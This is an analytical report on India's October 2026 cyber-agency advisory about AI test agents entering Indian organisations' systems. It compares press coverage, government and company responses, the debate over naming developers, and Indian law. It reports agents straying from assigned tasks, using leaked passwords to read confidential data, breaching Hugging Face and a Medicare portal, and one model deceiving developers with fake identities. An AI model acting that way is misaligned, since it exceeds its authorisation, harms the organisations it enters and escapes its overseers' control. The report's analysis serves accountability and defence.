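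Reuters wrote of "similar incidents of rogue AI behaviour worldwide" and a "growing global debate", but did not write that there was a list of countries. Readers could still get the impression of a long list, especially if they read only the summary above the article in The Straits Times. That summary, which the newspaper labels as AI-generated, mentions OpenAI and Anthropic but omits Australia, the only other country in Reuters' account.

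Britain is oddly missing from the list, since its government had reported stray agents in August, before Australia or India, and Reuters had interviewed the student who exposed one of them. The omission makes sense if the list covers only break-ins, because the attack on the myNetwork software failed, but less sense if it covers all countries that have reported rogue agents. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) came closest to including Britain, mentioning the British tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only in an illustration's hidden description.

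Other outlets made the connection in passing. Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, wrote in its headline that AI agents had entered Indian institutions "too". Hindustan Times attached the keyword "Hugging Face" to its explainer. The Express Tribune added links in Anadolu's text to its own stories about the Australian portal, American government sites and ChatGPT agents that leaked users' images. The linked stories covered two more countries, but only Australia had a national report.

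The same page also advertised a story in which the Chinese company Tencent said its agents "showed unintended browsing behaviour". Tencent's statement puts China on the list only if companies' reports count as well as governments'. If they do, the list should also include the home country of every other developer that has admitted to a stray agent.

The widest collection is *Rogue Ai Agents*, a page of stories from the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The stories cover unauthorised edits to wikis and millions of automated requests to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The page also includes a general article about agents with too much power. Sending a public service too many requests can be a serious nuisance, but it's a different problem from reading an organisation's confidential records.

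### The wording against the advisory

| Report | What the agents did | Whose systems or data | Victims who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In, 15 October | "reached the live systems"; "unauthorized access" | "Indian organizations" | None |
| PTI in The New Indian Express, 16 October | "reached"; "accessed" | "Indian organisations" | None |
| Reuters in The Straits Times, 16 October | "broke into" | "Indian firms" in the headline; "Indian organisations" in the first sentence | None |
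| Business Standard, 16 October | "reached"; "intrusions" | "Indian organisations"; "companies" | Some, by implication: "most" had no idea |
| Anadolu in The Express Tribune, 17 October | "accessed" | "Indian organisations" | None |
| Abdullahi, 20 October | "accessed" | "corporate data" | None |
| Pereira, 30 October | "AI attacks hit India" | "live Indian systems" | None |
| Goswamy, 16 November | "cyber incident carried out by an AI agent" | India's | Not in the summary |

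The phrase **"broke into"** was Reuters', not CERT-In's, although Reuters attributed the statement containing it to "India's cybersecurity agency". Whether it is accurate depends on how an agent got in. Many people would call it a break-in if someone without permission entered a house using a key from under the doormat, and by that standard the phrase suits an agent that logged in with a leaked password. It would fit poorly if an agent read a database through a cloud role open to anonymous visitors, because there would have been no barrier to get past.

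In an analysis that Deshmukh translated, The Hindu compared such weaknesses to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. It also compared public code and configuration files to a house's floor plan. That comparison is too mild, because a floor plan only helps a burglar prepare, while a working password in a public file lets anyone in.

"Broke into" can mislead mostly because articles use similar words for other countries' cases. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal made other people's servers run their commands. CERT-In reported nothing comparable about the test agents in India's case. If one short article describes all these cases as hacking or breaking in, a reader is likely to assume that the agents needed similar skill each time. Anadolu's "accessed without authorisation" is as short, and it makes clear that the agents had no permission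 without suggesting how hard it was to get in.

Reuters' headline used the word "firms". CERT-In wrote "organizations", which could include hospitals, universities and government departments as well as companies. Journalists may have taken "firms" from CERT-In's mention of "business records", but public hospitals have those too. If some of the Indian victims were public bodies, India's case is more like Australia's, where the victim was a government agency, than the headline suggests.

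Goswamy's summary says that India disclosed its "first cyber incident" by "an AI agent", but CERT-In reported "multiple voluntary disclosures" and used the plural for the companies, their models and the organisations. CERT-In's phrase "the attacker was an AI agent", which described a type of incident rather than the number of agents, may have caused the error. The singular makes the Indian report seem to describe one mishap that a single developer could explain and repair.

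Reuters wrote that this was India's first official account of such cases. "First" refers to when the government reported them, not when they happened. Nobody can say which intrusion came first without the dates that CERT-In withheld.

Business Standard reported that most of the companies had no idea that agents had entered their networks, but CERT-In wrote that none of the affected organisations in the disclosed cases had detected the access. Business Standard's "most" implies that some victims caught an agent by themselves. If they had, their methods would be worth copying, and the government would have a source of information besides the AI companies.

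*Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) repeated the error on the news site Rediff eight days later. The article appears to be by the same journalist, and its keywords name the same experts and their companies, so it isn't a second source for the claim.

Reuters' report also differed from CERT-In's in two smaller ways that aren't in the table. Reuters placed India in a debate about testing models "with advanced hacking abilities", but CERT-In mentioned only "research and evaluation activity", which could equally mean ordinary web research. Reuters also wrote that criminals returned to some victims "at greater depth", where CERT-In wrote "at greater scale". Greater scale means more damage across more systems rather than deeper access to one of them, though the difference hardly changes the story.

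The agencies got most of the story right, including that CERT-In had named no developer, that the companies had come forward voluntarily and that the victims had noticed nothing. The worst errors were in headlines and summaries, which are the parts most people read.

### Which reports kept the criminals apart

CERT-In made the two sets of cases somewhat easier to confuse. Its opening description lists the companies' disclosures and its own forensic analysis and threat hunting together as how the incidents came to light. It doesn't say until later that the disclosures revealed the test agents and the hunting revealed the criminal campaign. A reporter in a hurry could take the opening list to apply to every case, which may be why Bot Mutiny credits CERT-In's hunting with helping to reveal the test agents.

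PTI distinguished the test agents from the criminals. Its first sentence mentions both, but the report then describes "two distinct categories" and attributes the shorter attack times and repeat attacks only to the criminals. Reuters made the same distinction more briefly, introducing the criminals as "a second set of cases". Hindustan Times built its whole explainer around the difference. Business Standard also kept the campaign separate, so its mistake about the victims did not affect the rest of the article.

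Anadolu also separated the two, but so briefly that it is easy to miss. It mentioned the criminals' tools in one sentence, then reported in the next that "some organisations" were attacked again within days, without repeating that these were the criminals' victims. A reader could conclude that a test agent had attacked the same organisations again.

Headlines and summaries distinguished less clearly between the test agents and the criminal campaign. Abdullahi's headline is accurate about the test agents, but the summary beneath it goes on to describe how automation can speed up attacks, and CERT-In's evidence for that came from the criminal campaign. Pereira's headline uses "AI attacks" for both sets of cases, but the phrase fits only the campaign, in which criminals were attacking Indian organisations. As far as anyone has reported, the test agents were trying to finish tasks that had been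 meant for something else.

### Reasons to treat the reports as one series

The Hindu made the most careful comparison, pairing India with Australia rather than listing every known incident. It published its analysis less than a month after the Australian announcement. According to Deshmukh's translation, the newspaper noted that OpenAI's agent was given the specific task of researching public spending, met obstacles, acted without permission and reached a non-public part of a government system. CERT-In reported that the models in India had also gone beyond their assigned tasks.

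All of the agents were under test. In both countries, agents exceeded their authorisation and the developers did not prevent it.

The Hindu also noted that the victims had noticed nothing, and that both governments learned of the intrusions from companies that had searched their own records. OpenAI searched its records only after the Hugging Face breach forced it to. The newspaper warned that if the companies told India the way OpenAI first told Australia, in a private message to a single agency, the affected organisations and the public may be unable to find out that they were involved.

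Both governments depended on a company's willingness to look for the problem and tell them about it, and neither a password scanner in India nor a repaired web page in Australia will change that. This shared dependence is a good reason to consider the two cases together, and would be even if the agents had used completely different methods.

The two cases match in what the agents did without permission and in who discovered it, but the comparison goes slightly further than the evidence on why the agents did it. The Australian agent strayed after websites blocked it, which helps to explain its behavior. CERT-In described neither the Indian agents' tasks nor any obstacles they met. The agents may have been stuck, or they may simply have come across a password and used it.

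Reuters' longer list is harder to defend on these grounds. Hugging Face detected the intruders in its own systems and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If that breach is included, the cases on the list no longer all share India and Australia's dependence on companies. The Hugging Face case still belongs in a broader series about developers losing control of their tests.

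### Reasons for caution

CERT-In did not name the developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic made all the disclosures, India's report would show that a problem already public at two companies had also affected India. If other developers were involved, the report would be more important, because it would show that the failure was not limited to those two companies' models and methods. The reports read much the same in either case, so listing India beside the known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents can imply that those two companies were responsible, which CERT-In did not say.

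Because the Indian intrusions are undated, "latest" can safely describe only the government's announcement. The intrusions themselves may have happened before the Medicare breach, or even before Anthropic's first known incident in January. The companies' own disclosures also may not follow the order of the incidents. It is also unclear whether the Indian intrusions happened before or after the companies tightened their testing in the summer. If they happened afterwards, they would be evidence that the new precautions had failed.

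Some of the Indian cases may also be incidents that the companies had already counted. According to a Reuters story of 2 October that NDTV lists, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to its agents' activity and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn how far it went. If some of those groups are the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory, adding the Indian cases to OpenAI's total would count some incidents twice.

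New severe cases are less likely at Anthropic, which searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incident as severe as the four it had already identified. If Anthropic was one of the companies that wrote to CERT-In, its Indian case was probably one of those four or a milder one, unless the search missed it. CERT-In mentions only reading, which seems to fit a milder case better because all four known incidents involved more than that.

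India's government has reported that AI agents under test entered Indian organisations' systems. That puts India on the list of countries with such reports, whichever company ran the agents and even if that company had already counted the incidents in its own figures. Double counting would make a total of incidents too high, so TechCrunch's phrase "latest country to report" is better supported than any headline that implies a new wave of incidents.

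A country's place on the list also reveals little about the country. An agent looking for a figure or a flag on the open internet follows search results and working passwords, and the victim's country may have no effect on where it goes. India has many organisations online, so some of the victims were likely to be there. It joined the list when it did because companies searched their records and India's cyber agency chose to publish what they found.

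## How governments, companies and analysts responded to India's disclosure

Most of the public response to India's disclosure came from Indian commentators and from companies that sell security products. They had few details to discuss because CERT-In had withheld the names of the AI companies and the victims. The main dispute was over whether CERT-In should have withheld those names.

### Foreign governments

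Reuters' report in The Straits Times quoted no foreign government, and neither did Business Standard's report of the same day or The Hindu's analysis, which Deshmukh translated on 20 October. None of the three mentioned a reaction from Australia, the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, the European Union or China. Governments may have responded privately, later, or in statements that few journalists noticed, so the lack of coverage is only weak evidence that they stayed silent.

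It would be easy to understand if other governments did not respond, because CERT-In named no company for them to question and gave no dates to compare with their own records. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, they at least knew which company to ask about it.

Other measures from around the same time were not necessarily responses to India's disclosure. Under Reuters' report, The Straits Times linked to a story about a new Singaporean toolkit that helps firms test AI agents for safety and reliability, but the link doesn't show that Singapore was reacting to India. Australia was dealing with its own breach when it accepted its review's recommendations in November.

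Canada's statement about AI agents came before India's. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, described September reports of suspected agent activity on public Canadian government websites. Canada's cyber security centre said it had no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. The centre did not confirm that an agent had done anything unauthorised, so Canada is not a fourth country with a national report.

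### The AI companies

CERT-In received disclosures from more than one company, so at least two know their agents were involved. The Hindu found no mention of Indian systems in official statements from the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reuters quoted no AI company about the Indian cases either.

OpenAI is an obvious candidate for the developer of the agents India reported, because it had warned many organisations about its agents, but NDTV's summary of Reuters' story about those warnings does not mention India.

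The reports also extend beyond the American companies. A week after the advisory, *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) described a fleet of agents that independent researchers had traced in early October. The agents were reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests on Tencent Cloud, a Chinese service. They made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from Amap, the mapping service of the Chinese company Alibaba, and sometimes used credentials from a public code repository. No one has linked these agents to India, but their method matches the one in CERT-In's advisory.

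A denial would be useful only if the company had searched thoroughly. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, whose addresses are easy to recognise. Ruling out access to every Indian organisation would be much harder, because an Indian company may use a ".com" address and rent its servers abroad. A company with nothing to report might keep quiet too, rather than issue a denial that a later search could prove wrong.

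### An early test for India and the United States

In an analysis the Center for Strategic and International Studies published on 16 November, Goswamy calls the response to the disclosure an early test of whether New Delhi and Washington can "manage frontier AI risk together".

There is a good argument for involving Washington. India can tell its own organisations to change their passwords, but it has no inspectors inside American AI companies. If the agents came from one of those companies, the American government would be much better placed to examine the tests and require changes. It also has its own reason to care, since OpenAI's agents had strayed onto American government websites.

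India and the United States were already negotiating over AI when CERT-In issued its advisory. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reported in June that the United States was working on approvals for AI technology and wanted restrictions in place before companies distributed it widely. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, described a gradual release to trusted partners. India wanted assurances that it would not suddenly lose access to advanced models. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at the IT ministry.

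India also wanted to use American models to look for weaknesses in its most important digital systems. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan said in July that India was seeking access to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme in which large technology companies work together to secure critical software. He said that India had already started with the models it had, and that these were enough for 60% to 70% of the work.

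These negotiations make cooperation more likely because officials already had contacts and a shared interest in finding weaknesses early. But a government asking for access to a company's best model may be reluctant to accuse that company in public, which makes cooperation harder. Nobody has shown that this influenced CERT-In. Australia faced a similar conflict over American investment.

Goswamy's framing fits best if the developers were American, which CERT-In has not said. Washington could do little about a Chinese company's test agents. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the two governments had passed the test, since it takes place mostly in private. A clearer sign would be something outsiders could check, such as an agreement requiring companies in either country to promptly tell the other country's cyber agency when their agents enter systems there.

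Some Indian experts were also wary of following the American approach. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), published eleven days before the advisory, reported calls for rules specific to India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other risks from AI. India could write its own rules for AI companies and still ask the United States to help enforce them.

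### Ministers, Parliament and Indian analysts

CERT-In is part of the IT ministry, so its advisory was in a sense the ministry's statement. Reuters and Business Standard quoted no minister. The Hindu called on the ministry to go further by investigating the cases, gathering details and drawing up a policy to protect the country's systems.

The IT ministry is the obvious ministry to run such an inquiry, but it would be examining a matter that its own agency had chosen to keep confidential. The home ministry might also want a role, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentioned reports that it had sought control of CERT-In. Carnegie also expected amended rules on each ministry's cyber security duties to improve coordination.

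India's Parliament does not normally sit in October, so its members had no early chance to question ministers. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, had answered a question about AI and cyber security on 30 July, eleven weeks before the advisory. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) reported that he warned of automated searches for targets, rapid exploitation of software flaws and stolen credentials. He also described AI systems that CERT-In uses to detect malicious websites, a certificate in AI security for professionals, and exercises for 1,470 people from 345 organisations.

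These measures prepare organisations for attackers, but they offer less protection against an agent that strays from a test run in another country. Training would help if it persuaded programmers to keep passwords out of public code. A system that detects malicious websites would not flag an AI company's agent logging in with a leaked password.

In *Agentic AI*, a newspaper column of 28 November 2026, opposition member of parliament Manish Tewari argued that India was focusing too much on rules for AI-generated content, which had dominated public debate but covered only a fraction of the risk. He wanted security requirements for what he called "agentic loss of control", with measures to make incidents less likely and less harmful.

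The summary at the top of Tewari's column is about Britain, where Mythos 5 had used fake identities to deceive software developers. That case is more vivid than anything CERT-In published. An Indian politician explaining the danger to voters can describe the British case step by step, but can't do that with the Indian ones.

India's debate about regulation also predated the advisory. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that recent incidents had revived an argument over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing of the most advanced models. The same month, Ravindran and Joshi's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026) called for independent checks of AI systems, rules giving different users different levels of access, and mandatory incident reporting. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian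 Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines.

CERT-In's advisory gave Ravindran and Joshi an Indian example for their argument. They pointed out that India had detected the criminals on its own, but not the test agents. They wrote that if only the companies keep records of such incidents, countries will depend on "corporate good faith for both detection and disclosure". In their view, even perfect disclosure would not be a robust security strategy.

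They are right about the dependence, but a larger national defence force would reduce it only partly, because a test agent that logs in with a valid password leaves few traces. CERT-In could instead search public code for exposed passwords and keys that belong to Indian organisations and warn the owners. It would not need to know which agent might use them.

Mandatory reporting would not solve the detection problem either, because a company can report only what it has found. The independent checks that Ravindran and Joshi proposed could help if inspectors also examined how a developer monitors its test runs. Such checks would be easier to arrange for a laboratory in India than for one in California.

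### Advice from security companies

Business Standard asked four executives at companies that sell security or technology services what organisations should do. Some of their advice is useful, but they have an interest in describing the problem as one that customers can pay to fix.

Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis overstated the problem when he said that a breached credential makes an intrusion invisible to any security measure. A company can notice when a contractor's account logs in from an unfamiliar country or reads records the contractor has never needed. It can also plant a fake password in its code and set an alarm to go off when someone tries it. But Chhabra is right that many ordinary defences are designed to detect more conspicuous activity, such as the 6.8 million malicious hits that, according to Seth, India's election platform countered on vote-counting day in May.

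Ganesh Iyer of Trellix advised companies that use AI-powered defences to ask for concrete evidence that the product can detect misuse of a valid credential and follow activity across systems in real time. A buyer could test for credential misuse by having an employee log in with a colleague's password, with permission, and checking whether the product detects it.

Sunil Sharma of Sophos recommended that organisations treat every AI agent as a separate identity, give it as few permissions as possible and keep testing apart from live systems. Atul Arya of Blackstraw wanted a person to approve an agent's consequential or irreversible actions. This advice is sensible for organisations that run their own agents, and would also make sense for the AI companies. The Indian victims couldn't have limited the agents' permissions or required a person's approval, because they had not deployed the agents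 that entered their systems.

Sharma's suggestion that organisations rehearse for an incident at 2 am also applies to companies that might learn about an intrusion from an unexpected email, as Services Australia did. Their staff would need to know who should read the message and which password to change. JSA notes that CERT-In's May blueprint also recommends formal procedures for reporting incidents to senior managers.

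### Should CERT-In name the developers?

The Hindu called on CERT-In to publish the details of every reported intrusion, including the name of the company responsible. It noted that the agency had not even said where the intrusions came from.

Naming the companies would let outsiders check their accounts of what happened. If one company caused most of the cases, its methods would deserve close attention, whereas cases spread across five companies would suggest that the whole industry tests its agents carelessly. Researchers could also find out whether the Indian cases are already in the totals OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Companies that expect the public to learn about their mistakes would have another reason to prevent them.

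The case for confidentiality is that CERT-In depends on the companies to report intrusions. If naming them led even one to stop reporting, CERT-In might never hear about that company's next intrusion. Naming could also punish the wrong companies. A company that searched millions of old runs and reported three intrusions would get bad publicity, while a competitor that never searched would look blameless.

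Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before sharing the reports, because people are more willing to admit errors when they don't expect to be punished. The comparison is imperfect, since a pilot is an individual who may lose their career, while an AI company is a powerful organisation. A crash is also much harder to hide than an intrusion the victim never noticed.

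Publicity does not always stop companies from reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents under their own names in July, faced heavy criticism and went on to disclose more. However, they chose when to publish the incidents and how to describe them. They might tell less to an agency that could name them at any time.

Under rules the government made in 2013, CERT-In also generally needs written consent or a court order to identify an organisation that reported a cyber incident or was affected by one. The exceptions include national security and improving the country's cyber security. CERT-In might be able to use one to justify naming a developer, but its silence was normal under the rules. Indian citizens also have little chance of getting the names through a freedom of information request, because the government exempted CERT-In from most of the Right to Information Act in 2023. In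 Australia, by contrast, a minister tabled the government's messages about the Medicare breach.

The case for keeping companies' names confidential is quite strong, but the case for withholding the number and dates of the intrusions and the kinds of tasks the agents were doing is much weaker, because publishing those details would not have exposed anyone. CERT-In could also promise to keep a company's name confidential only if the company reports quickly, tells the victims and deletes their data, so that a company that delayed for months would risk being named.

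Confidentiality does not justify keeping the victims uninformed. They also have an interest in knowing whose agent was responsible, particularly if they want compensation.

### What Indian law required in October 2026

India had no law written specifically for AI agents that leave a test environment. Older laws on cyber incidents and unauthorised access covered parts of the problem, and most of the new data-protection duties had not yet taken effect.

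| Law | Foreign developer whose agent got in | Indian organisation that noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In's 2022 directions on incident reporting | Arguably had to report within six hours of discovering the access | Had to report within six hours of learning about it |
| Information Technology Act, section 43 (unauthorised access) | Could owe compensation | Could claim compensation |
| Information Technology Act, section 66 (crime) | Liable only for dishonest or fraudulent access | Could complain to the police |
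| Information Technology Act, section 43A (careless security) | Unlikely to apply | Could owe compensation to people who lost out |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, breach notices | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

#### Reporting an incident

CERT-In's directions of 28 April 2022 require companies, government bodies, data centres and other service providers to report certain kinds of cyber incident, including unauthorised access to computer systems and data, within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. The following month, CERT-In published guidance that limited the six-hour deadline to more serious cases, which include data breaches.

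An organisation that had not noticed the access did not break this rule by failing to report it. But once an AI company or CERT-In told the organisation, it had six hours to report the access, even if CERT-In already knew. That is very little time to check an unexpected message about a password in old code.

The developer's position is less clear. CERT-In's guidance applies the directions to foreign companies that offer services to users in India, which would include the maker of any chatbot popular there. It also says any entity that notices an incident should report it. On this reading, an AI company that found an intrusion into an Indian system in its old records had six hours to tell CERT-In, whereas OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

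But CERT-In called the companies' disclosures "voluntary", which suggests that it did not consider them mandatory. The directions seem to have been written for the owners of attacked systems, and the guidance is not itself law. The government could settle the question by stating that a developer must report when its agent enters someone else's system. That would be a faster way to get the mandatory reporting that Ravindran and Joshi want than passing a new AI law.

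The directions also require organisations to keep their system logs for 180 days. This may be too short for intrusions that developers discover only when they search old runs. Anthropic found its January incident in August. By then, an organisation that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the relevant ones and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the agent read.

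CERT-In can demand information from companies and other people under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, so it could have asked the developers for their records without waiting for the inquiry The Hindu proposed. It is not known whether it did. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide, says the agency typically acknowledges a notification promptly and gives a detailed response within 24 hours. If it responded that quickly here, it acted far faster than Services Australia.

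#### Unauthorised access

Section 43 of the Information Technology Act makes a person liable to pay compensation for accessing a computer, or copying data from it, without permission from its owner or whoever is in charge of it. The claimant doesn't have to prove a dishonest motive. The section also doesn't require a technical barrier to have been broken, so it could cover an agent that used a leaked password and perhaps one that read a database through a badly configured cloud role.

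Because an agent is not a legal person, a court would have to decide whether the developer gained access through it. The argument that it did is fairly strong, since the developer chose the task, ran the agent on its own computers and gave it an internet connection. The developer could reply that it never intended or expected the access. A victim might also struggle to show much damage if the agent only read a few records, although a forensic examination could be expensive.

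Section 66 makes the same acts a crime when someone commits them "dishonestly or fraudulently". Prosecutors would struggle to prove dishonesty or fraud against a developer that wanted an ordinary research task done and itself reported the intrusion. The section fits the criminals in CERT-In's other set of cases much better, because they wanted money. An offence like the "failure to prevent" one proposed in Australia would not require proof of intent.

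Under section 75, the Act applies to conduct outside India by people of any nationality if the conduct involves a computer in India. According to Deshmukh's translation, CERT-In described the affected systems as being in India. But many organisations rent cloud servers in other countries, so an agent that entered an Indian company's database hosted in Singapore might fall outside the section.

Enforcing the law is harder than establishing jurisdiction. Indian police who wanted records from an American company's test runs would probably need help from the American authorities. Getting those records would be a concrete goal for the cooperation that Goswamy writes about. A victim seeking compensation faces a more basic obstacle, because it can't bring a claim against a company whose name it doesn't know.

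#### Personal data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation to notify the Data Protection Board and every affected person of any breach of the personal data it holds. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to prepare for most of the duties, including breach notices, which become compulsory in May 2027.

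In October 2026, this Act therefore did not require an Indian company to tell its customers if an agent had read their records. This makes CERT-In's silence about Indian citizens' data more important, because people whose details were in the records may never hear about it from the company, the agent's developer or the government.

Even after May 2027, the duty will fall mainly on the organisation that held the data. That organisation will have to send the Board a detailed account within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, so again it will have no deadline until it notices the breach or someone tells it. The Act covers the handling of data abroad only when it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A developer that sells a chatbot in India could argue that an internal test run is unrelated to those sales, even if the run left Indian customers' details in its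 logs.

Until the new Act fully takes over, section 43A of the Information Technology Act requires a company that is negligent in securing sensitive personal data, such as passwords, bank details or medical records, to compensate people who suffer a loss as a result. An organisation that left the key to its customer database in public code might well count as negligent. It could then be entitled to compensation from the developer under section 43 while owing compensation to its own customers under section 43A.
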